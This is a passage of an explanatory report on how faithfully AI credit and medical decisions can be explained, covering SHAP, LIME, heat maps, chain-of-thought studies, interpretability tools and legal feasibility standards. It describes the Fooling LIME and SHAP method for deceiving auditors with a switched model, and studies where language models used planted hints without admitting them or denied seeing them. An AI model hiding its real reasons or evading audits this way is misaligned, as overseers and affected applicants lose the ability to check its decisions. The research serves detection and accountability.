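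Testers can also compare explanation methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They counted results as disagreeing when the methods gave different top inputs, ranked inputs differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

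The team then ran six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and found that the methods often disagreed. It also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. In the worked example, SHAP gives the missed payment 35 points, while deleting it raises the score by 50, and both figures are correct. Methods can even legitimately disagree about whether a factor helped or hurt. On the scorecard, the applicant's income counts against her when compared with the maximum and in her favour when compared with people who just pass. Regulators should worry, however, that the professionals in the study had no reliable way to tell a harmless difference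 from an error, and that an applicant who receives only one letter doesn't even know a difference exists.

Agreement between explanation methods proves little either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more often. This may make a model simpler and so easier to explain, but once a developer has trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

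Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, compared SHAP results for a file with those for its nearest plausible counterfactuals and found that small, realistic changes can shift the attributions a lot. Some of these shifts accurately reflect the model. In the worked example, the missed payment's share drops from 35 to 20 for an applicant with a longer credit history because the model treats the same missed payment differently. But the shifts make the shares a poor guide for an applicant whose circumstances will have changed a little by the time she reapplies. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that in practice people often treat such explanations as authoritative accounts of what mattered.

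### Deceiving LIME and SHAP on purpose

The discussion so far assumes an honest lender. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how a dishonest company could mislead regulators and customers who can query its model but not look inside. LIME and SHAP both feed altered files to the model, and these files often look unlike real ones, so a company can train a detector to tell them apart. The system then uses a discriminatory model for real files and switches to a harmless one for altered files, so the resulting explanations describe the harmless model.

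The team built such systems from three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the first two datasets, the discriminatory models used only race, and the harmless models used invented inputs unrelated to race. For the loans, the discriminatory model used only gender, and the harmless model used the size of the repayments relative to income. The detector was a random forest of 100 trees. According to the paper, the standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race or gender as important in any test case.

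This failure is unusually clear because the right answer was a single input, which the team knew in advance. It applies only to deliberate fraud, though, and an investigator who could read the code would find the switch. *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence, while Günther and colleagues cite newer work on developing a model together with explanations that always look harmless.

The attack also works less well when an auditor checks a counterfactual against real files. If two real applicants differ only in gender and the lender approves only one, the discriminatory model made both decisions and the auditor can see the difference. The auditor would need enough near-identical pairs, which may be hard to find in a small portfolio.

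Bordt et al. (2022) conclude more broadly that post hoc methods are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims where the company giving the explanation and the person receiving it have conflicting interests, and that other mechanisms can often achieve those aims better. The company chooses the method and its settings, and several explanations are usually defensible, so it can pick the one that suits it without lying. A lender and a refused applicant are a fair example, since the lender gains nothing from an explanation that helps the applicant contest the refusal.

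### Heat maps for image models

An image model has no named inputs to delete, so the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing where in the image one pattern appeared. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, say pneumonia, would rise if each grid became more active. It weights each grid by this figure, adds the grids together, drops negative values and stretches the result over the image. The resulting map shows where the model detected something but not what it detected, so a bright patch over a lung could mean fluid, a rib or a tube already inserted to treat the patient.

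In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful heat map should change completely as this happens. Maps from Grad-CAM and from plain gradients did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same. These two methods were mostly tracing edges in the image, and their maps looked convincing because people expect a good explanation of why an image was classified as a bird to outline the bird. Passing the test shows only that a heat map depends on the model, not that it correctly shows how the model reached its output.

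Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps for chest X-rays with the areas that radiologists had outlined as diseased. Grad-CAM generally came closest of the methods tested, but all of them were significantly worse than a radiologist at locating disease. Grad-CAM lagged furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. A poor match could come from the map or from the model, so the study doesn't prove that heat maps are unfaithful, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the film, a faithful map highlights the label and scores badly. The study is better evidence that doctors shouldn't use heat maps to find disease.

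These studies examined older networks, and later work suggests that the model matters as much as the method. Günther and colleagues note that gradient maps of ordinary image networks tend to be noisy, while people can often interpret those from networks trained to be robust, meaning that slight changes to the image change the output little.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Researchers have also studied whether better methods could fix these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues considered methods, such as SHAP, whose attributions add up to the output's difference from a baseline, and whose attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. The paper proves that, for reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether raising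 an input would raise the output. The table of three models with shares of 35 and 25 shows a small version of the same problem. As a remedy, the paper proposes running the model repeatedly to answer a specific question, which can work better than attribution.

In a paper later titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by what the recipient learns from it. An applicant who knows her score can rule out every model the lender might be using that would have scored her differently. The explanation lets her also rule out those that would have given her a different explanation. It is informative if the set of models that remains is less complex than the set she had with the score alone. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of models can fit labels assigned by coin toss.

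For linear models, the gradient at one point is very informative, because together with the score it determines the whole model. SHAP values are not informative for decision trees in general, and neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative for differentiable functions in general. The proof for gradients is that whichever model fits the random labels best can be altered in only a tiny area around the applicant so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The model behaves the same everywhere else, so the explanation rules out almost nothing.

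Explanations become informative again if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its trees are shallow or that its output can't change faster than a certain rate. The developer can also guarantee that an explanation holds for all files close enough to the applicant's. According to the paper, current local explanations are meaningless without such assurances, and it is hard to imagine that they would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

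That conclusion is too strong for the applicant with the false missed payment. The theorem concerns what she can infer about how the model treats other files, and she mainly wants to know about her own. If the lender reruns her file without the missed payment and the model approves it, she knows that the entry was decisive and can contest the refusal on that basis, even though she has learned almost nothing about the model as a whole. The theorem is a much bigger problem for a supervisor who hopes to judge a model from a sample of individual explanations. It also limits what the applicant can plan, because the counterfactual describes one exact file, and next year her income and debts will be different too.

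The paper also points out that faithfulness is not enough as a standard. A law that required only faithfulness would accept the explanation "We refused you because the model's output was refusal," which is faithful but useless.

### What defenders of these methods reply

Legal specialists have also found the methods inadequate. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from the law on data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. It concludes that each field needs different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness and confidence estimates for the explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts SHAP and contrastive explanations of a credit decision. In nine questionnaires and six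 interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The sample is small, but ordinary borrowers are unlikely to find such explanations easier to understand than legal experts did.

Wojciech Samek, who leads a research group on explainable AI in Berlin, defends explanation methods by pointing to what they have already found. He told Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, that researchers had for years judged models only by performance, until explanation methods revealed that some models were relying on shortcuts. In a well-known case, a model recognised horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared on many of the horse photographs. Even an inexact heat map could direct a researcher to the corner of the picture containing the notice, and the researcher could then remove it and see whether the model still recognised the horse.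 *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks.

This is a good defence of heat maps and SHAP values as tools for developers, who can test the explanations. The applicant can't run the model, so she can't test the explanation she receives. A lender could largely solve this problem by using SHAP to find likely reasons, then rerunning the model on her file to confirm them before writing to her.

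The case for counterfactuals is stronger. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* defends them because they show where an intervention would have changed the outcome, and it considers the objection that they are only post hoc. Counterfactuals don't show how the model combined its inputs, but someone who wants to contest a decision or correct a file can often do without that information, as long as the counterfactual is true.

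A lender that uses boosted trees would have a weak case for claiming that no faithful explanation is technically feasible. It can run the applicant's file with each fact changed, then with pairs of facts changed, and report the realistic changes that reverse the refusal. It may have to choose which values to try, and it can't promise that the same changes would reverse a refusal next year, but it can still tell the applicant that her missed payment was decisive.

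A hospital would find it harder to test whether a shadow on a chest X-ray led a model to its diagnosis. Someone has to replace the shadow with healthy tissue, and nobody knows exactly what the patient's lung would look like without it. Software can fill in plausible tissue, but if the diagnosis then changes, the hospital must still rule out that the model reacted to traces of the editing rather than to the missing shadow.

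## Whether decisions of large language models can be explained faithfully

Because text is easier to edit than an X-ray, the lender with the language model can delete the missed payment from the applicant's file, run the file again and be fairly sure that the model isn't reacting to traces of the editing. But someone has to suspect the missed payment first, and the file contains thousands of details that could have mattered. With a faithful explanation, the lender wouldn't have to search through them. It could look for such an explanation in the chain of thought that the model wrote before the word "refuse", in the model's answer when asked why, or in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the file.

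### Planted hints

Since nobody can judge faithfulness just by reading, researchers test chains of thought in cases where they know the reason because they planted it. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint. The disclosure rate is:

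(switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test. Its hints always suggest wrong answers, and it uses only questions that the model gets right without a hint, so the model's errors are unlikely to explain a switch to the hinted answer. The questions are open-ended because a model choosing from four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. A second language model reads each chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

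Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased the prompts for a set of reasoning tasks, for instance by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern or by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

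Unlike those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were specially trained in reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested both in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, including a user's own opinion and an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an applicant can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

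Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the newest from early 2026. In 41,832 runs on 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

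Even the most encouraging of these rates depend on which text a lender reads. Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate block before the answer that users see. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning blocks but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, though some of the gap may arise because answers are shorter. Whatever the cause, a lender that copies the model's final answer into its letter sends the applicant the text less likely to mention what influenced the decision.

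The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's test, while DeepSeek's non-reasoning model did so 7% of the time. Young cites another experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The scoring method matters too, since three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A lender therefore can't look up how faithful its model is and would have to test it by planting missed payments in loan files and counting how often the model's reasoning mentions them.

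### What the hint tests miss

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, because an explanation can omit things without misreporting anything. If the debts and the missed payment both counted against the applicant, a paragraph about only her debts is accurate but incomplete. It doesn't help her if the missed payment is the only error she can correct.

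A model can acknowledge more cues without explaining its answers more faithfully. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a way of adjusting a model's activations so that it mentions cues more often. The adjusted model might mention a cue that had no effect on its answer, or rely more on a cue because the adjustment draws attention to it. The paper therefore also counts how often the model uses a cue without acknowledging it. Similarly, if a developer trained its model to list every negative item in a credit file, the model would disclose missed payments more often, but the applicant still would not know which item led to the refusal.

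A loan file normally contains no planted hint, so the tests may also exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at ordinary questions without hints and still found unfaithful reasoning. A warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models generally did better but were not entirely faithful. The language model that rejected a badly spelled loan application and gave the credit score as the reason is a similar case.

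Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to chains of thought or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and larger models were less faithful on most tasks. The lender could do the same by rewriting the paragraph to call her debts manageable. If the model still refuses, the sentence about her debts probably wasn't decisive. If the model now approves, the lender learns that the written reasoning affects the decision, but not what in the file led the model to write it.

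The best evidence in favour of chains of thought concerns hard problems. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, because the hint gives it the answer. If it has to calculate the answer from the hint, it may need to write down the steps, which anyone can then read. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated this effect, which Emmons and colleagues had reported in 2025, across eleven models. A judge model looked for any reference to an answer planted in the prompt's metadata when the hint was simple, and for the intermediate steps of the calculation when it was complex.

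A missed payment is more like a simple hint, because a model can notice it and hold it against the applicant without any calculation, just as it can with bad spelling. Adding up her debt repayments from six months of bank statements does require calculation. The chain of thought is therefore probably more reliable about her debts than about the missed payment, which is the entry she needs to correct.

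Models can also solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A lender that upgrades its model could make better decisions but get less informative reasoning.

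### Asking the model why it refused

The lender could also ask the model to explain its refusal afterwards. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an explanation that does not match the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimates the total while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it did this, the model describes the method children learn at school, with the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

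The same could easily happen with loans. A language model's training text includes many refusal letters, and those letters often mention debts. When asked why it refused a loan, the model can cite the applicant's debts because such letters typically do, whether or not the debts affected its decision.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) discusses asking a model follow-up questions to find out whether it suspected that it was being tested. The paper's two reservations about this method also apply to the loan. The model can draw inferences from the whole file that it had not drawn when it answered, and the method assumes that the model reports honestly. Even a direct denial is weak evidence, since models in earlier work described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) used a hint in a question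 and then wrote that they had seen none.

Asking the model to explain its decision is still worthwhile if the lender treats the answer as a list of possible reasons and checks those reasons by rerunning the file, as it might do with SHAP values.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

To avoid relying on what the model writes, researchers look at its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each piece of text at each layer. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

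A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations **x** at some layer.
2. An encoder turns each **x** into a much longer list, **a** = f(W₁**x**), where f sets weak values to zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and only a few features are active at a time.
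3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from the active features, **x̂** = W₂**a**.
4. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λS(**a**), where S is a penalty that grows as more features become active.
5. People, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label.

Without the penalty, the network could rebuild the activations by mixing everything together again, but too strong a penalty makes it drop information, so the result is a compromise. The label is also an interpretation, and a feature that someone labels "missed payment" might respond to any kind of lateness.

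### How attribution graphs link features

A list of active features shows what the model represented, but the lender needs to know which of them led to "refuse". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace this. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to learn features that reproduce what the model's neurons do with the activations. They then replaced the neurons with these features to get a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret.

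The replacement is rough. The largest version for a small 18-layer model gave the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was nearly certain. To study one particular prompt, the team therefore adds the missing amounts back in as "error nodes", so that the outputs match exactly. It also holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. After that, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

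A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active feature *s* is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to *t*. An attribution graph is the network of all these influences, from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. The influences on each feature add up to its total input.

Suppose such a graph for the applicant's refusal showed that "refuse" received 3 units from an "unreliable payer" feature, 2 from a "heavy debts" feature and 4 from error nodes. Among the labelled features, her payment record would have mattered more than her debts. But 4 of the 9 units would come from computation that the features didn't capture and researchers can't interpret. That computation could involve her postcode, her spelling or nothing important.

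Full graphs can have millions of links even for short prompts, so software removes the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can still remain, so researchers group nodes with similar meanings by hand.

### Testing a link by intervening

The graph describes the replacement model, and the original model could compute the same output differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

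If the model uses that middle step, changing the step should change the answer. When the team suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found using a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. An explanation that mentioned only the two steps would be faithful but incomplete.

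In the loan case, researchers could suppress the "missed payment" features while the model processes the file and see whether "refuse" becomes less likely. Deleting the missed payment from the file is a similar test and much easier. Suppressing features is more useful when the lender can't simply delete the suspected cause. For example, if the model inferred from the covering letter that the applicant was an immigrant, the clues might be spread throughout the text, but researchers might be able to suppress the inference itself.

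### What circuit tracing could explain, and at what cost

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The method can't explain why the model attended to one part of a text and not another, because it holds attention patterns fixed. This is a serious gap for a loan file, since the applicant might well want to know why the model attended to one line of her credit record.

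Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that a trained person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, and more time for the follow-up tests. Although this is fast for research, it is slow for a lender that refuses hundreds of people a day.

A loan decision is also harder to explain than the published examples. The file may run to thousands of words, and each graph explains only one word of output. One graph could cover the decision if the model writes "refuse" straight away. But if it writes a paragraph of reasoning first, the graph for "refuse" may lead back mainly to that paragraph, and researchers then need more graphs to explain the paragraph itself. The 2025 results give no reason to expect a satisfying account in a quarter of such cases.

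### Doubts about features, and models built to be readable

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became sceptical of sparse autoencoders in 2025. It published negative results on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a linear probe worked better. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring the results.

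The success of probes only partly helps a lender. A probe can detect a concept that someone has already chosen, so it could show that the model had registered the missed payment, but not that the model used it in the decision. A probe also doesn't list the concepts nobody thought to look for, and the prospect of getting such a list was one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders.

OpenAI researchers tried changing the language model instead. In late 2025 they described small models trained with most of the connections between neurons forced to zero. This let them trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right kind of quotation mark. These models are far less capable than the ones a lender would use, and they are expensive to train for what they can do. The approach could eventually give lenders a language model that is easier to interpret,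 but it does little to explain why an existing one refused an application.

### Training models to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use language models to describe activations in words. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation **h** and writes a short description of it, and the other reconstructs the activation as **ĥ** from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² small, on the theory that if an activation can be recovered from its description, the description must contain much of what the activation encodes. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

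The two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method has already explained why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions showed that the model repeatedly represented the user as really being a Russian speaker, well before it wrote anything in Russian. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

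The descriptions also contain many false statements, including claims about the text that anyone can check and find wrong. Further training did not reduce how often they occurred. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. But a loan applicant needs a detail, such as "a missed payment last spring", rather than a theme, such as "doubts about repayment".

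Even a true description shows only what the model had represented at that point, which may not have affected its decision. The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. This worked only about half the time. A lender could similarly change "missed a payment" to "always paid on time", but if the model still refused the loan, the lender wouldn't know whether the missed payment was irrelevant or the edit had failed.

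Other systems, called activation oracles, answer specific questions about an activation. A lender might want to ask one whether the missed payment caused the refusal. But in the same team's tests, simple rewording of a question shifted the scores by around 10%, and the oracles sometimes gave confident answers that were made up. The question also hints at what a made-up answer could contain, so an unprompted description that mentions a missed payment is better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle.

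### Interpretability research at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of past incidents.

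The change is a setback for anyone who wants a complete account of how a language model reached a decision, since two of the leading teams no longer prioritize it. But investigating an incident is quite similar to investigating a contested loan decision. Lindsey writes that incident investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision. The loan applicant is asking the same kind of question, though the incidents investigated this way so far have been things like break-ins to real computer systems.

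Auditing experiments give some idea of what the newer tools add. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. The agent did better with activation descriptions, and could succeed with them even without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but missed what the habits had in common. Research on them continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported in June on a new variant.

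Tools that need less computation are improving too. The Jacobian lens uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In October, Anthropic described a version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, although the team asks readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. By contrast, activation descriptions take about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per activation and become impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A loan file with several months of bank statements could exceed that length, so someone would have to choose which parts to examine.

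### What the applicant could get today

Today, the lender can best explain a refusal to the applicant by rerunning her file. Suppose it runs the file 100 times as it stands and gets 84 refusals, then 100 times without the missed payment and gets 22. The gap is 62 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the lender can tell her that the missed payment made refusal far more likely. It can also say something about her own refusal, although the model's output is partly random. At most 22 of the 84 refusals would have happened without the missed payment, so it made the difference in at least 62 of them, or 74%, subject to the margin of error.

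The reruns support this limited claim but don't rule out other causes. A lender that tests 30 facts this way needs 3,000 more runs, which is practical for a contested case because software can do them overnight.

For the test to work, the lender must remove every trace of the missed payment, including the late fee in the bank statement and the apology in the covering letter. It must also let the model write a new chain of thought each time. If it kept the old one, which might mention an unreliable borrower, the model could still refuse the applicant because of that text, and the missed payment would seem to have had no effect on the decision.

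What else someone can find out depends mostly on their access to the model.

| Access | Who usually has it | What it adds for one refusal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | The lender, and any auditor it admits | How much a given fact changes the chance of refusal | Causes that nobody thought to test |
| The full chain of thought | Anyone who runs an open-weight model; otherwise the developer decides | Possible causes to test | Influences the model didn't write down |
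| Activations and parameters | The developer, or anyone who runs an open-weight model | Concepts active at the time, and tests that suppress them | Most of the computation |
| Training data | Usually only the developer | Where a strange reaction came from | Whether that reaction decided this case |

A lender that rents a closed model through the internet can do the reruns but can't look inside. In principle, a lender that runs an open-weight model can also examine its internal workings. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released their description systems for some open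 models. For other models, someone has to train a new system. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips for a model of 27 billion parameters.

Few lenders employ anyone who can use these tools, so most would have to hire a specialist. After several days, the specialist might report that features related to late payment were active when the model wrote "refuse", and that suppressing them made refusal less likely. This finding would support the result of the reruns. The analysis would be most useful where the reruns revealed no cause, because it could suggest one that the lender had not thought to test.

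All of this requires the same model that the lender used to refuse her. Developers regularly replace their models, so if a lender rents one, the old version may be gone by the time she complains. The lender should record the model version, the instructions and the complete file for every decision, and get the developer to keep the old version running for as long as applicants can contest a refusal.

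## Whose ability counts, and how a research result becomes a legal standard

If a lender rents a closed language model and must give applicants any "technically feasible" explanation, it owes them a fuller explanation when the developer's abilities count than when only its own do. The phrase doesn't specify whose abilities count, the date at which feasibility is judged, or who must prove that an explanation is or isn't feasible.

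Courts have filled the same gaps in other laws, in cases about a reactor, defective products, tugboats, factory air and car exhaust. These cases were not about explanations and do not bind Korean courts, but they cover the main possible readings of "feasible": feasible for this company, customary in its industry, available on the market, or shown anywhere in science. Some American laws also count technology that an industry has yet to develop.

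### Three levels of technical standard in German law

In December 1972, German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the Act and compared its wording with two weaker standards.

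The weakest standard refers to "generally recognized technical rules". A court applying it only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology. A law can instead refer to the "state of the art", which includes methods not yet generally recognized or proven in practice. This standard keeps up better with new technology, but officials and judges find it harder to establish the facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to scientific knowledge itself. The court approved because the required protection would then rise as science advanced, without new legislation.

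SHAP would probably count as generally recognized among people who build credit models, whatever its flaws. The activation descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in 2026 are part of scientific knowledge, but few people outside research have used them.

The court also held that if science calls for a precaution that engineers can't yet provide, the authorities must refuse the licence. The company that wanted to build the reactor therefore bore the risk of infeasibility, and had to satisfy the authorities that it had taken the necessary precautions. The court accepted some residual risk, but the more serious the possible harm, the less likely that harm had to be. A feasibility qualifier on the duty to explain AI decisions instead puts the risk of infeasibility on the applicant whom the decision affects.

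Article 8 of the EU's AI Act, with its "generally acknowledged state of the art", mixes the two weaker German levels.

### The development-risk defence

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, producers had to pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The development-risk defence let a producer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

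Britain's version referred to whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this excused any producer who took the normal precautions in its industry. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge under the directive includes the most advanced research, whatever the industry's usual practice. The law presumes that the producer knows this research, so the producer can't plead ignorance. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. To use the defence, the producer must prove that this knowledge was not enough to discover the defect. Britain still won, because the Commission had to prove the breach and could not cite any British judgment that misread the directive.

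The Advocate General, who advises the court, had illustrated accessibility by contrasting two studies. One was by an American university and appeared in an international English-language journal. The other was similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which retells the example in *The development risks defence*, argues that online publishing and machine translation have made it unrealistic to plead lack of access. The difficulty now is finding the valid results among many unreliable ones.

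Interpretability research has the same problem. Most of it is free online, but a lender can't assume that every published method works. Google DeepMind's team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders after working on them itself. A lender that rents a model also has no access to methods the developer keeps secret, though the developer could hardly call them inaccessible if it were the defendant.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old directive for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and keeps the defence. According to a recital in the text issued by the Council of the EU (2024), the test is "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the company knew. Member states may keep existing rules that deny producers the defence if they notify the Commission by that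 date, and may introduce new ones for specific kinds of product.

The new directive also makes opacity a disadvantage for the company, whereas under a feasibility qualifier it can be an excuse. An injured person still has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise. According to the Council of the EU's text, she doesn't have to explain the AI system or how its characteristics make her case harder to prove.

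The woman who was refused a loan can't sue under this directive, which covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. The comparison with explanations is also imperfect, because a defect is often easier to discover than the reason for one decision. For example, a tester could discover the defect that a model refuses badly spelled applications more often, without explaining any particular refusal. A court could still borrow the principle that a company can't rely on its ignorance of published research.

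### When a whole industry lags

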